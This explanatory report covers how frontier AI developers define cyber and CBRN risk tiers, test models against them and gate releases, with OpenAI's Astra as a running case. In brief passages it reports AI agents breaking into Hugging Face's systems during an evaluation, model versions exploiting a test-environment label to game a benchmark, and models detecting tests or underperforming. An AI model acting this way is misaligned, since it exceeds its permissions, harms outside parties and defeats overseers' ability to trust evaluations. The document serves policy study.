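# Release restrictions tied to cyber and CBRN risk tiers in frontier AI, and who verifies them

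## What a deployment gate is

A deployment gate is a rule that an AI developer may not release a model, or may not release it to everyone, until the developer has met stated conditions. The companies that build the most capable AI models have written such rules for themselves since 2023. They sort models into risk tiers, or defined levels of dangerous capability, and attach precautions to each tier. Most of the rules cover misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, for instance, its developer promises to have strong protections in place before the public can use it.

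The rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. No natural boundary separates these from other models, so lawmakers use the computing power used in training as a proxy for capability. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

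A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. A gate therefore has to cover theft as well as use, because the filters on a company's own service do not affect a stolen copy. Nor do they affect copies of a model whose weights the company has published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that developers cannot recall models released this way and that users can more easily remove the safeguards.

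### Where the idea came from

The evaluation group ARC Evals, later renamed METR, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. Anthropic was the first major AI company to adopt one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level set the security and deployment measures required for a given degree of capability. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever the measures its models required were not ready.

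In the announcement, Anthropic (2023) compared the policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. The comparison is only partly apt because an aircraft maker needs a certificate from a public authority, whereas Anthropic's board approved the policy and Anthropic applied it. The biosafety model is also an imperfect fit, as the company acknowledged, because the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built, while the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens.

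OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded models from low to critical in four risk categories. On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind published *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which described "Critical Capability Levels" and early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reached one. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic (2026) has since described the shared principle as an "if-then" commitment: if a model passes a certain level of capability, stricter safeguards must follow.

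### Why cyber and CBRN

Ten of the twelve policies in METR's comparison cover both cyberattacks and some form of chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI has been the most explicit about its reasons. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability closely only if five criteria are met. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and the company must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be new, meaning people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. California set a much lower threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

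Biological weapons fit these criteria because lack of expertise is one barrier to making them, and a model can supply expertise. Cyberattacks fit because they depend on scarce skilled labour, which a model can replace. Nuclear weapons fit less well. OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological risks from the group it tracks closely in 2025, arguing that nobody can fully study them without classified information and that obtaining fissile material remains a formidable barrier. It also uses its biological tests as the indicator of chemical weapons risk. A "CBRN tier" can therefore rest mostly on evidence about biology.

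The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in cyber operations, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The case for concern about biology is more precautionary. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. It is still unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials holds novices back.

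That help is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Any claim about uplift depends on what tools the person is assumed to have without the model. Anthropic's 2023 baseline was search engines and textbooks. It deliberately excluded rival language models, because otherwise each company could use the last dangerous release to justify the next one. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021. A developer that compared its model with chatbots already on sale would find much less uplift in the same test results. That smaller quantity, the risk a model adds to what others have already released, is called its marginal risk.

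Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capability. They include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, automated filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and protection of the weights. Most of them also hinder honest users. Inside Privacy's summary of the international report noted that harmful cyber uses are difficult to restrict without also slowing the people who look for vulnerabilities to fix them.

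### The five steps

Company documents divide the process in different ways, but a release decision under any of these frameworks comes down to roughly the same sequence:

1. Define a tier.
2. Test the model.
3. Declare which tier it has reached.
4. Apply the restrictions that go with the tier.
5. Approve the release.

Companies define their own tiers. At OpenAI, an internal panel of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models (accounts of how a harm would come about) that the definitions are based on. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds.

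Testing is much harder to check, because an outsider needs access that only the developer can grant. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and adds what it calls deep dives, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, when its advisory group wants more evidence. To draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, testers need a version that rarely refuses and the best available tools and prompts. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It promises independent evaluations when it judges that a release warrants them and when they are "available and feasible", which gives the company a lot of discretion.

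Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish told VentureBeat in 2023 that when one company both tests and releases its models, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy". Tests could also miss a dangerous capability because it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Declaring a tier requires judgement. OpenAI's advisory group weighs test scores together with everything else it knows. In 2026, after more than two years of experience, Anthropic reported that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies did not settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time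 the studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite this uncertainty.

An outside reader has the same trouble with less information. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two tiers. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said Astra had reached that tier. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI described successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A reader can compare those results with the definition, but the definition gives no number for "many".

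Outsiders can test some of a gate's restrictions more easily than its other parts. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can try to get past its refusals and filters. Outsiders can't do the same for the security of the weights, or for safeguards on a model that the company uses only internally. Before release, OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company brings in outside testers if it thinks they are needed.

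A developer's own management decides whether to approve deployment. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. California does not require a permit, but a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new frontier model. It must also state the extent of third-party involvement and make no materially false statements about its compliance. Outsiders can later hold the company to what it published, but these rules do not let them see the evidence. The November 2025 update to the international report found such commitments hard to verify from outside, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Second key update*.

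### Capability, safeguards and residual risk

Release announcements often conflate what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains with those safeguards in place, although each needs separate evidence.

Astra's Critical rating, for example, describes capability, meaning what the model can do with the right tools and access. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate measures one safeguard. Residual risk also depends on how many attackers try, whether they can repeat a successful jailbreak, whether the filters and account monitoring catch what the refusals miss, and how much damage follows if they don't. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is a claim about residual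 risk, but it did not quantify that risk.

Mixing up the three can also make a rule look stricter or looser than it is. In 2023 OpenAI promised to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation. When it rewrote the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions. That is accurate, but the two scales measure different things. The old ceiling applied to a model with its safeguards on, so a model that scored high before mitigation could still have qualified. The new High tier describes capability without counting safeguards. OpenAI replaced a fixed ceiling on the score after mitigation with a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

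### What a gate can restrict

The mildest outcome is full release with filters. Everyone can use the model, but refusals, automated filters and monitoring restrict access to its dangerous abilities. These safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers.

A tighter option is trusted access, in which the company releases a version with fewer restrictions to vetted users. One model can fall under both arrangements. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, then extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company decides who counts as trusted, and it has a commercial interest in that decision. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream.

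A developer can also keep a model for internal use only. Under the California law this does not count as deployment, although large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Keeping a model in-house does not by itself contain it. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside AI company, during a cyber evaluation.

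The most drastic restriction is a halt to development. Of the twelve policies METR compared, eight set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical tier until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. When Astra approached that tier, OpenAI slowed the model's release. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

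On 7 August OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Hugging Face break-in prompted part of this, so the episode is limited evidence of whether a tier alone can stop a company's training. OpenAI also set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them.

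## How each developer defines its cyber and CBRN tiers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all define their tiers by what a model would enable someone to do. Their definitions are fairly similar for models that could help people with little expertise make a known chemical or biological weapon. They differ much more on cyberattacks, which have no row in the threshold table of Anthropic's main policy, and on nuclear and radiological weapons.

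Developers often change these definitions, so a tier claim means little without knowing which version of the policy it refers to. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It was the fifth version of the year, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April.

OpenAI's definitions are older, from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model got there. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026. The update was not ready when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical two weeks later, and it referred readers to the 2025 framework.

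### Chemical and biological weapons

A model reaches OpenAI's High tier if it gives "novice" actors enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. The help has to be "meaningful" and "counterfactual", which means the person could not have managed as well without the model. OpenAI worries that models at this tier would make terrorist attacks with familiar agents more likely and more frequent.

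Anthropic's lower threshold is nearly the same as OpenAI's High tier. It applies to models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" a chemical or biological weapon. Read literally, this is a slightly higher bar than OpenAI's, because a model that helped only with producing an agent, and not with spreading it effectively, could be High at OpenAI but fall short of Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic also requires the weapon to have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so a crude poison that could kill a handful of people would not count.

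Google describes the attacker by resources instead of training. Its CBRN Critical Capability Level applies when a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in a set of reference scenarios, and this adds expected harm "at severe scale". The tier therefore covers a trained biochemist working alone, who isn't a novice, but may not cover a rich group of novices.

In version 3.1, Google added a lower CBRN tier, the Tracked Capability Level. The assumed attackers are the same as in the higher tier, but their attacks would do "significant but not severe harm". Google's two tiers therefore differ in the size of the harm, while the main step up at OpenAI and Anthropic is from known weapons to new ones.

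A model reaches OpenAI's Critical tier for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the group that includes anthrax and smallpox. It also reaches the tier if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Under this second criterion, the threat can be an agent already on a regulated list and need not be new.

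Anthropic's higher threshold is the most detailed of the three companies' biological tiers. It concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The assumed attacker is a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it lets this team carry out the entire project, from designing the agent to disseminating it, when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests that "small number" means something like hundreds.

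Anthropic adopted that wording recently. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published terms, the earlier text was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the "updated threshold". If ConductAtlas's summary of the old text is right, the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could save an expert-backed team a lot of time without being able to replace one of the world's best specialists.

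Google has no tier specifically for expert teams or novel weapons. A model that was useless to amateurs but valuable to a well-funded programme would fall under Google's CBRN tiers only if Google considered the programme medium-resourced.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's High tier for cybersecurity applies when a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition's two examples are automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, from getting in to achieving the attacker's goal, and automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI's main concern is that automation would allow many more of the attacks that skilled people already carry out, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

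A model can reach OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI fears that, at this tier, one person could cause a catastrophe alone by breaking into military or industrial systems or into OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says more generally that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce new ones.

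*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praised the framework's clearer structure, but its author was "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber".

OpenAI has since used both tiers, placing earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High and moving Astra to Critical. In plain language, OpenAI said the Critical rating meant that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without a person guiding each step". This is slightly looser than the formal definition because it allows occasional human help, which "without human intervention" does not, and it omits the requirements about critical systems and severity levels. The summary doesn't amend the framework, so anyone who checks the rating should use the formal text.

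Google has a single cyber tier, which a model reaches by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google has no Tracked Capability Level for cyber, so a model that adds some risk but falls short of the severe level has no tier. The definition doesn't specify an attacker, type of target or task. To apply it, Google has to estimate how much damage a model's abilities would cause, whereas OpenAI can compare a model's test results with a description of what a Critical model can do. Google's definition is closer to what people care about, since an impressive exploit may do little harm, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

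The threshold table in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four rows, none of which is about cyberattacks. Two cover chemical and biological risks, and the others cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research and development. The research row mentions weapons development as one field in which fast progress could threaten international security, but Anthropic's evaluations for that row currently cover only AI research.

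The reason is probably the policy's purpose. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most, and the policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses statutory definitions of catastrophe, including the one in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in separate compliance documents.

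In announcing its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, Anthropic said the framework covers cyber offence as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework has its own tiers for these risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to detail a plan for complying with it.

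Anthropic's cyber tiers appear in the framework it publishes under SB 53, not in its best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. This affects their legal force, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, while the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary.

Anthropic restricts cyber capabilities even though its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no public threshold for how capable a model must be before such restrictions are required. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". The programme's three "access tiers" sort customers by the access they need, whereas risk tiers sort models by capability.

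### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Google is the only one of the three companies whose main policy has a tier for nuclear and radiological weapons. Its CBRN levels use the same wording for all four types of weapon, although these weapons differ enormously in how hard they are to make and how many people they could kill.

OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological capabilities in its Research Category, which is for capabilities that could lead to severe harm but do not meet all of the company's criteria for close tracking. The category covers models that could enable someone to create a radiological threat, or could significantly speed up the development of a nuclear one without detection. It has no High or Critical level. If a model showed such abilities, OpenAI would "heighten safeguards" in consultation with the US government. It also trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about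 building weapons and tests whether they do.

OpenAI's reasons for this arrangement, mainly the need for classified knowledge and scarce fissile material, are much stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, needs neither fissile material nor a secret weapon design. OpenAI acknowledges that the two risks are distinct, but gives priority to nuclear research because a nuclear attack would do far more harm. A dirty bomb might well fall short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but Google's lower CBRN tier could cover such an attack.

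Anthropic's earlier "CBRN-3" threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied to models that could "significantly assist" people with basic science backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons, as Anthropic explained when it activated its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's current table covers only chemical and biological weapons. Radiological and nuclear risks, like cyber risks, are now in the Frontier Compliance Framework.

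### OpenAI's second set of tiers

OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses different names for the tiers. It is the company's published framework under the California law and also summarises how OpenAI follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has three tiers for cyber offence and three for CBRN.

Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, for both cyber and biology. Tier 2 for CBRN uses the framework's definition of High. Tier 2 for cyber is close to High but specifies an assumed attacker, "small organizations", which the framework does not. Tier 1 covers models less capable than High. In biology, such a model offers a minimal advantage over search engines or makes work slightly easier for experts. In cyber, it may give "material technical assistance" to attacks that use known methods.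 A model can therefore be in a tier without reaching the level at which the framework requires special safeguards.

When OpenAI published its new framework on 28 May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and that the new framework applies relevant parts of it to legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework can go further than the law requires and doesn't depend on a legal threshold for computing power.

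The two documents define severe harm very differently. OpenAI's governance framework includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident, the same figures as in the California law. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The upper tiers are still nearly identical, because OpenAI uses the harm figures to decide which risks to track and defines the tiers only by capability, so a lower harm figure does not lower the bar for Tier 2 or Tier 3.

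The CBRN heading is also broader than the tiers beneath it. Tiers 2 and 3 refer only to biological and chemical threats.

### The definitions compared

The table compares the tiers in each company's main policy. "Not stated" means that the tier's own wording, including its footnotes, does not cover the point.

| Tier | Assumed attacker | What the model enables | Size of harm | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
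| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Novice with a basic technical background | Creating known threats | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI: Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or the model acting alone | A dangerous new threat, or the full production cycle of a regulated or new one | Comparable to a novel CDC Class A agent (given as an example) | Not stated |
| OpenAI: High, cyber | Not stated | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale operations | Not stated | "Existing" bottlenecks |
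| OpenAI: Critical, cyber | Anyone with a broad goal, or the model acting alone | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or new end-to-end attacks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google: CBRN Tracked Capability Level | Low to medium resourced | Uplift in reference scenarios | Significant but not severe | No generative AI |
| Google: CBRN Critical Capability Level | Low to medium resourced | Uplift in reference scenarios | Severe | No generative AI |
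| Google: cyber Critical Capability Level | Not stated | Uplift with high-impact attacks | Severe | No generative AI |
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical and biological | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Potentially catastrophic | Not stated |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological | Well-resourced team | Replacing a world-leading specialist in the whole project | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
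| Anthropic: cyber | No row in this policy | | | |

The year chosen for a fixed baseline affects how much uplift a model shows. For a novice, tools from 2021 are nearly the same as tools without generative AI, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons includes GPT-4, so the same model will show less uplift against it. OpenAI's High tier for cyber refers to "existing" bottlenecks without giving a year. If that means bottlenecks that exist at the time of the test, they disappear as automated tools spread, and a later model has fewer left to remove.

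A baseline also applies only when deciding which tier a model is in. Once Google has found that a model reached a level, it may consider other companies' public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore make a Google model easier to release, though they don't affect its tier.

Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" can, on its own, be read in two ways. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size, so a model that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people from 1% to 2% would add 100 expected deaths a year. That model would reach the tier if the phrase covers any added risk of a severe attack, but it may not if the added expected harm must itself be severe. The tier gives no figure for "severe". Google refers readers to a glossary for the terms in its framework.

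OpenAI also does not say how much help is "meaningful" or how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is. Taken literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that produced only the most dangerous exploits, so OpenAI presumably means "up to and including the most severe". In the governance framework, OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but they contain no test scores or counts.

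Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A fixed test score could become meaningless within months, and a company could train towards it. Anthropic also admits the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

Companies could define their thresholds more precisely without using test scores. Anthropic's footnotes to the novel-weapons threshold give the attacker's budget, the number of specialists and the baseline year, so outsiders have specifics to dispute. OpenAI could similarly clarify "many" by naming the kinds of systems it means and roughly how many a model must defeat.

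### Other developers

Most of the large Western developers have published similar policies. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with frontier safety policies includes Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft. All four covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons in their 2025 policies, and Amazon and Microsoft also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Developers also borrow from one another. For example, OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing the five criteria it uses to choose which capabilities to track.

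The main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, were not on METR's list, and readers had no comparable company tier to check for their models at that time. The gap is significant because these companies have released the weights of many of their models.

### One model under each scheme

A new model could, without human help, find a previously unknown flaw in a widely used program and write a working exploit for it, but give a novice little more help with biology than a search engine would.

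Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the model is below High for biology. It is at least High for cyber because it automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Whether it is Critical depends on its targets. If it mostly breaks poorly maintained web applications, it stays at High. If it also breaks several hardened browsers and operating systems, OpenAI has to decide whether these are "many" and whether they count as "critical systems". Under the governance framework, the same model would be Tier 1 for CBRN and Tier 2 or 3 for cyber.

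The answer is less clear if the model finds the flaws but a person writes the exploits. Neither of OpenAI's two examples of High capability quite fits this case, since one requires exploitation and the other a complete operation. But OpenAI introduces these examples with "including", so it could still decide that finding flaws was the bottleneck and that the model had removed it.

Under Google's framework, the original model reaches neither CBRN tier. For cyber, Google has to judge how much harm would follow. A steady supply of zero-days in popular software could support high-impact attacks, but defenders could use the same model to find and fix the flaws first. An attacker with an exploit also still has to choose a target, get access and do damage. Google already cites automated defence as a reason not to recommend stronger protection for the weights of models at its cyber level. If it concluded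 that the added harm was real but not severe, the model would fall in no cyber tier, even though OpenAI would rate it High or Critical.

The model would cross neither of the chemical and biological thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and its ability to find zero-days would not count towards the other two. Anthropic would have to assess that ability under the cyber tiers of the Frontier Compliance Framework. A statement that the model "did not reach any weapons threshold in our Responsible Scaling Policy" would be true but would not cover the model's most dangerous ability.

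A model with the opposite strengths could coach a novice through making and spreading a known pathogen that could kill thousands of people, but would be a mediocre hacker. OpenAI would rate this model High, and Anthropic would put it over the non-novel threshold. Google would place it in one of its two CBRN tiers, most likely the upper one.

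## How a developer decides which tier a model has reached

Developers test abilities related to a tier's definition, such as whether a model can solve laboratory problems that defeat most virologists, and use the results to argue whether the model fits that definition. They cannot test the fit directly because no developer will ask volunteers to build a real weapon. Automated tests usually come first because they are easy to repeat on many versions of a model. Experts also probe the model by hand. Trials with human participants come closest to real misuse but are the slowest.

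Not every release gets a full assessment. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if that version is clearly more capable and the added capability could undermine Google's reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess the chemical and biological abilities of its small model Claude Haiku 5.5. It explained on its Transparency Hub that it did so because the model was not at the frontier (Anthropic, 2026).

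### Automated tests

Developers often compare a model's score on an automated test with the scores of human experts. To decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the High tier for biology, OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work. It chose this subject because, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, especially the kind people learn by doing and rarely write down. On three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the fourth, which covers tacit knowledge, it is the consensus score of a group of experts.

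| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

A model that refuses a question looks as if it doesn't know the answer, so OpenAI also calculates scores with refusals counted as correct, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows. This adjustment decided the tacit-knowledge result. Astra passed three of the four thresholds with refusals counted as correct and two without the adjustment. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, but said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

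The thresholds are based on human scores from small groups. Twelve scientists set the baseline for TroubleshootingBench, so the scores of two or three of them determine its 80th percentile.

For the Critical tier in biology, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments. It also tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, which, unlike the public version, does not refuse dangerous requests. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests. On the one test that OpenAI kept from earlier models, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. The other three tests were new, and OpenAI admitted that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so a good deal of expert opinion went into the thresholds.

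Tests like these are better at ruling a tier out than at showing that a model has reached it. Answering questions about laboratory problems is easier than carrying out a whole project, so a model that fails the questions probably can't coach anyone through a project, but a model that passes might not be able to either.

A test can also be faulty. Astra scored 0% on an older protein test, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had used a label in the test environment to work out how many correct answers each question had. OpenAI has retired the test.

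### Elicitation and safety margins

A low score rules out a tier only if the testers brought out most of what the model can do. In its expert-led cyber tests, OpenAI ran Astra in Codex, its software for coding agents, at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents in parallel. Even so, the company warns that fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more ability. Google similarly says that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than Google puts into testing for it. Models may also detect that they are being tested, or perform below their true ability in a test.

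Developers leave a margin between the score that prompts concern and the tier itself. Google, for example, sets alert thresholds below each Critical Capability Level to flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. The margin therefore has to cover all the progress that could happen between two assessments. If a model's score on a test typically rose by ten points in that time, and Google associated the level with a score of 80, the alert would have to go off at 70 or lower. Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

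When a model sets off an alert, Google examines how close it is to the Critical Capability Level, with outside experts if needed. Google may then decide that the model is still far from the level and update the alert threshold. Some updating is sensible, since an alert that every new model sets off is useless. But Google's framework describes the thresholds without giving their values, so outsiders can't tell whether an update was justified or just convenient. Google says that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

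In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on 10 December 2025, OpenAI said it was building in a margin for cyber risk by planning as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

### Acting when a tier cannot be ruled out

Test results often leave a model somewhere between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. When developers cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, they have applied that tier's precautions. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to a published summary of the model's *System card*. After expert red-teaming, a trial of how much the model helped people acquire biological weapons, and several sets of automated tests, Anthropic still could not rule out the tier that required ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them.

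The rule reduces one type of error by allowing more of another. A false negative leads the developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If the error is a false positive, strong safeguards on a harmless model hinder honest users for no benefit, take up the developer's time and reduce its sales.

A developer might accept many false positives if the harm from missing a dangerous model far exceeds the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the tier, L the expected harm if it has and the developer does nothing, and C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth applying when p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (C + L). If the harm is 99 times as large as the cost, they are worth applying at any probability above 1%.

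The "cannot rule out" rule needs a probability threshold, because nobody can rule out anything with complete certainty. OpenAI gave no probability when it used the phrase about Astra. A company that acted at 1% could describe its decision in the same words as one that acted at 40%. And if a developer treats every new frontier model as High to be on the safe side, the rating no longer helps anyone distinguish between them.

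Anthropic seems to apply a less cautious rule to its higher biological threshold, which covers novel weapons. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A strict "cannot rule out" rule would probably have put Mythos 5 over the threshold. Anthropic gave it expanded biology safeguards anyway, so the declared tier does not reliably show which precautions were applied.

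### How OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra. It announced this the next day. That conclusion led to stricter security controls more than three weeks before the company declared on 1 September that Astra met the tier.

The most notable evidence is Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for progress. The score combines five attempts at each flaw, so 100% means that Astra succeeded at least once on all 41, though not necessarily on every attempt. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

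Still, the score is fairly weak evidence about the Critical tier. The benchmark gives the model publicly known flaws and the code that fixed them, whereas the tier's first condition concerns flaws that nobody has found yet. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned about some of the benchmark's flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one.

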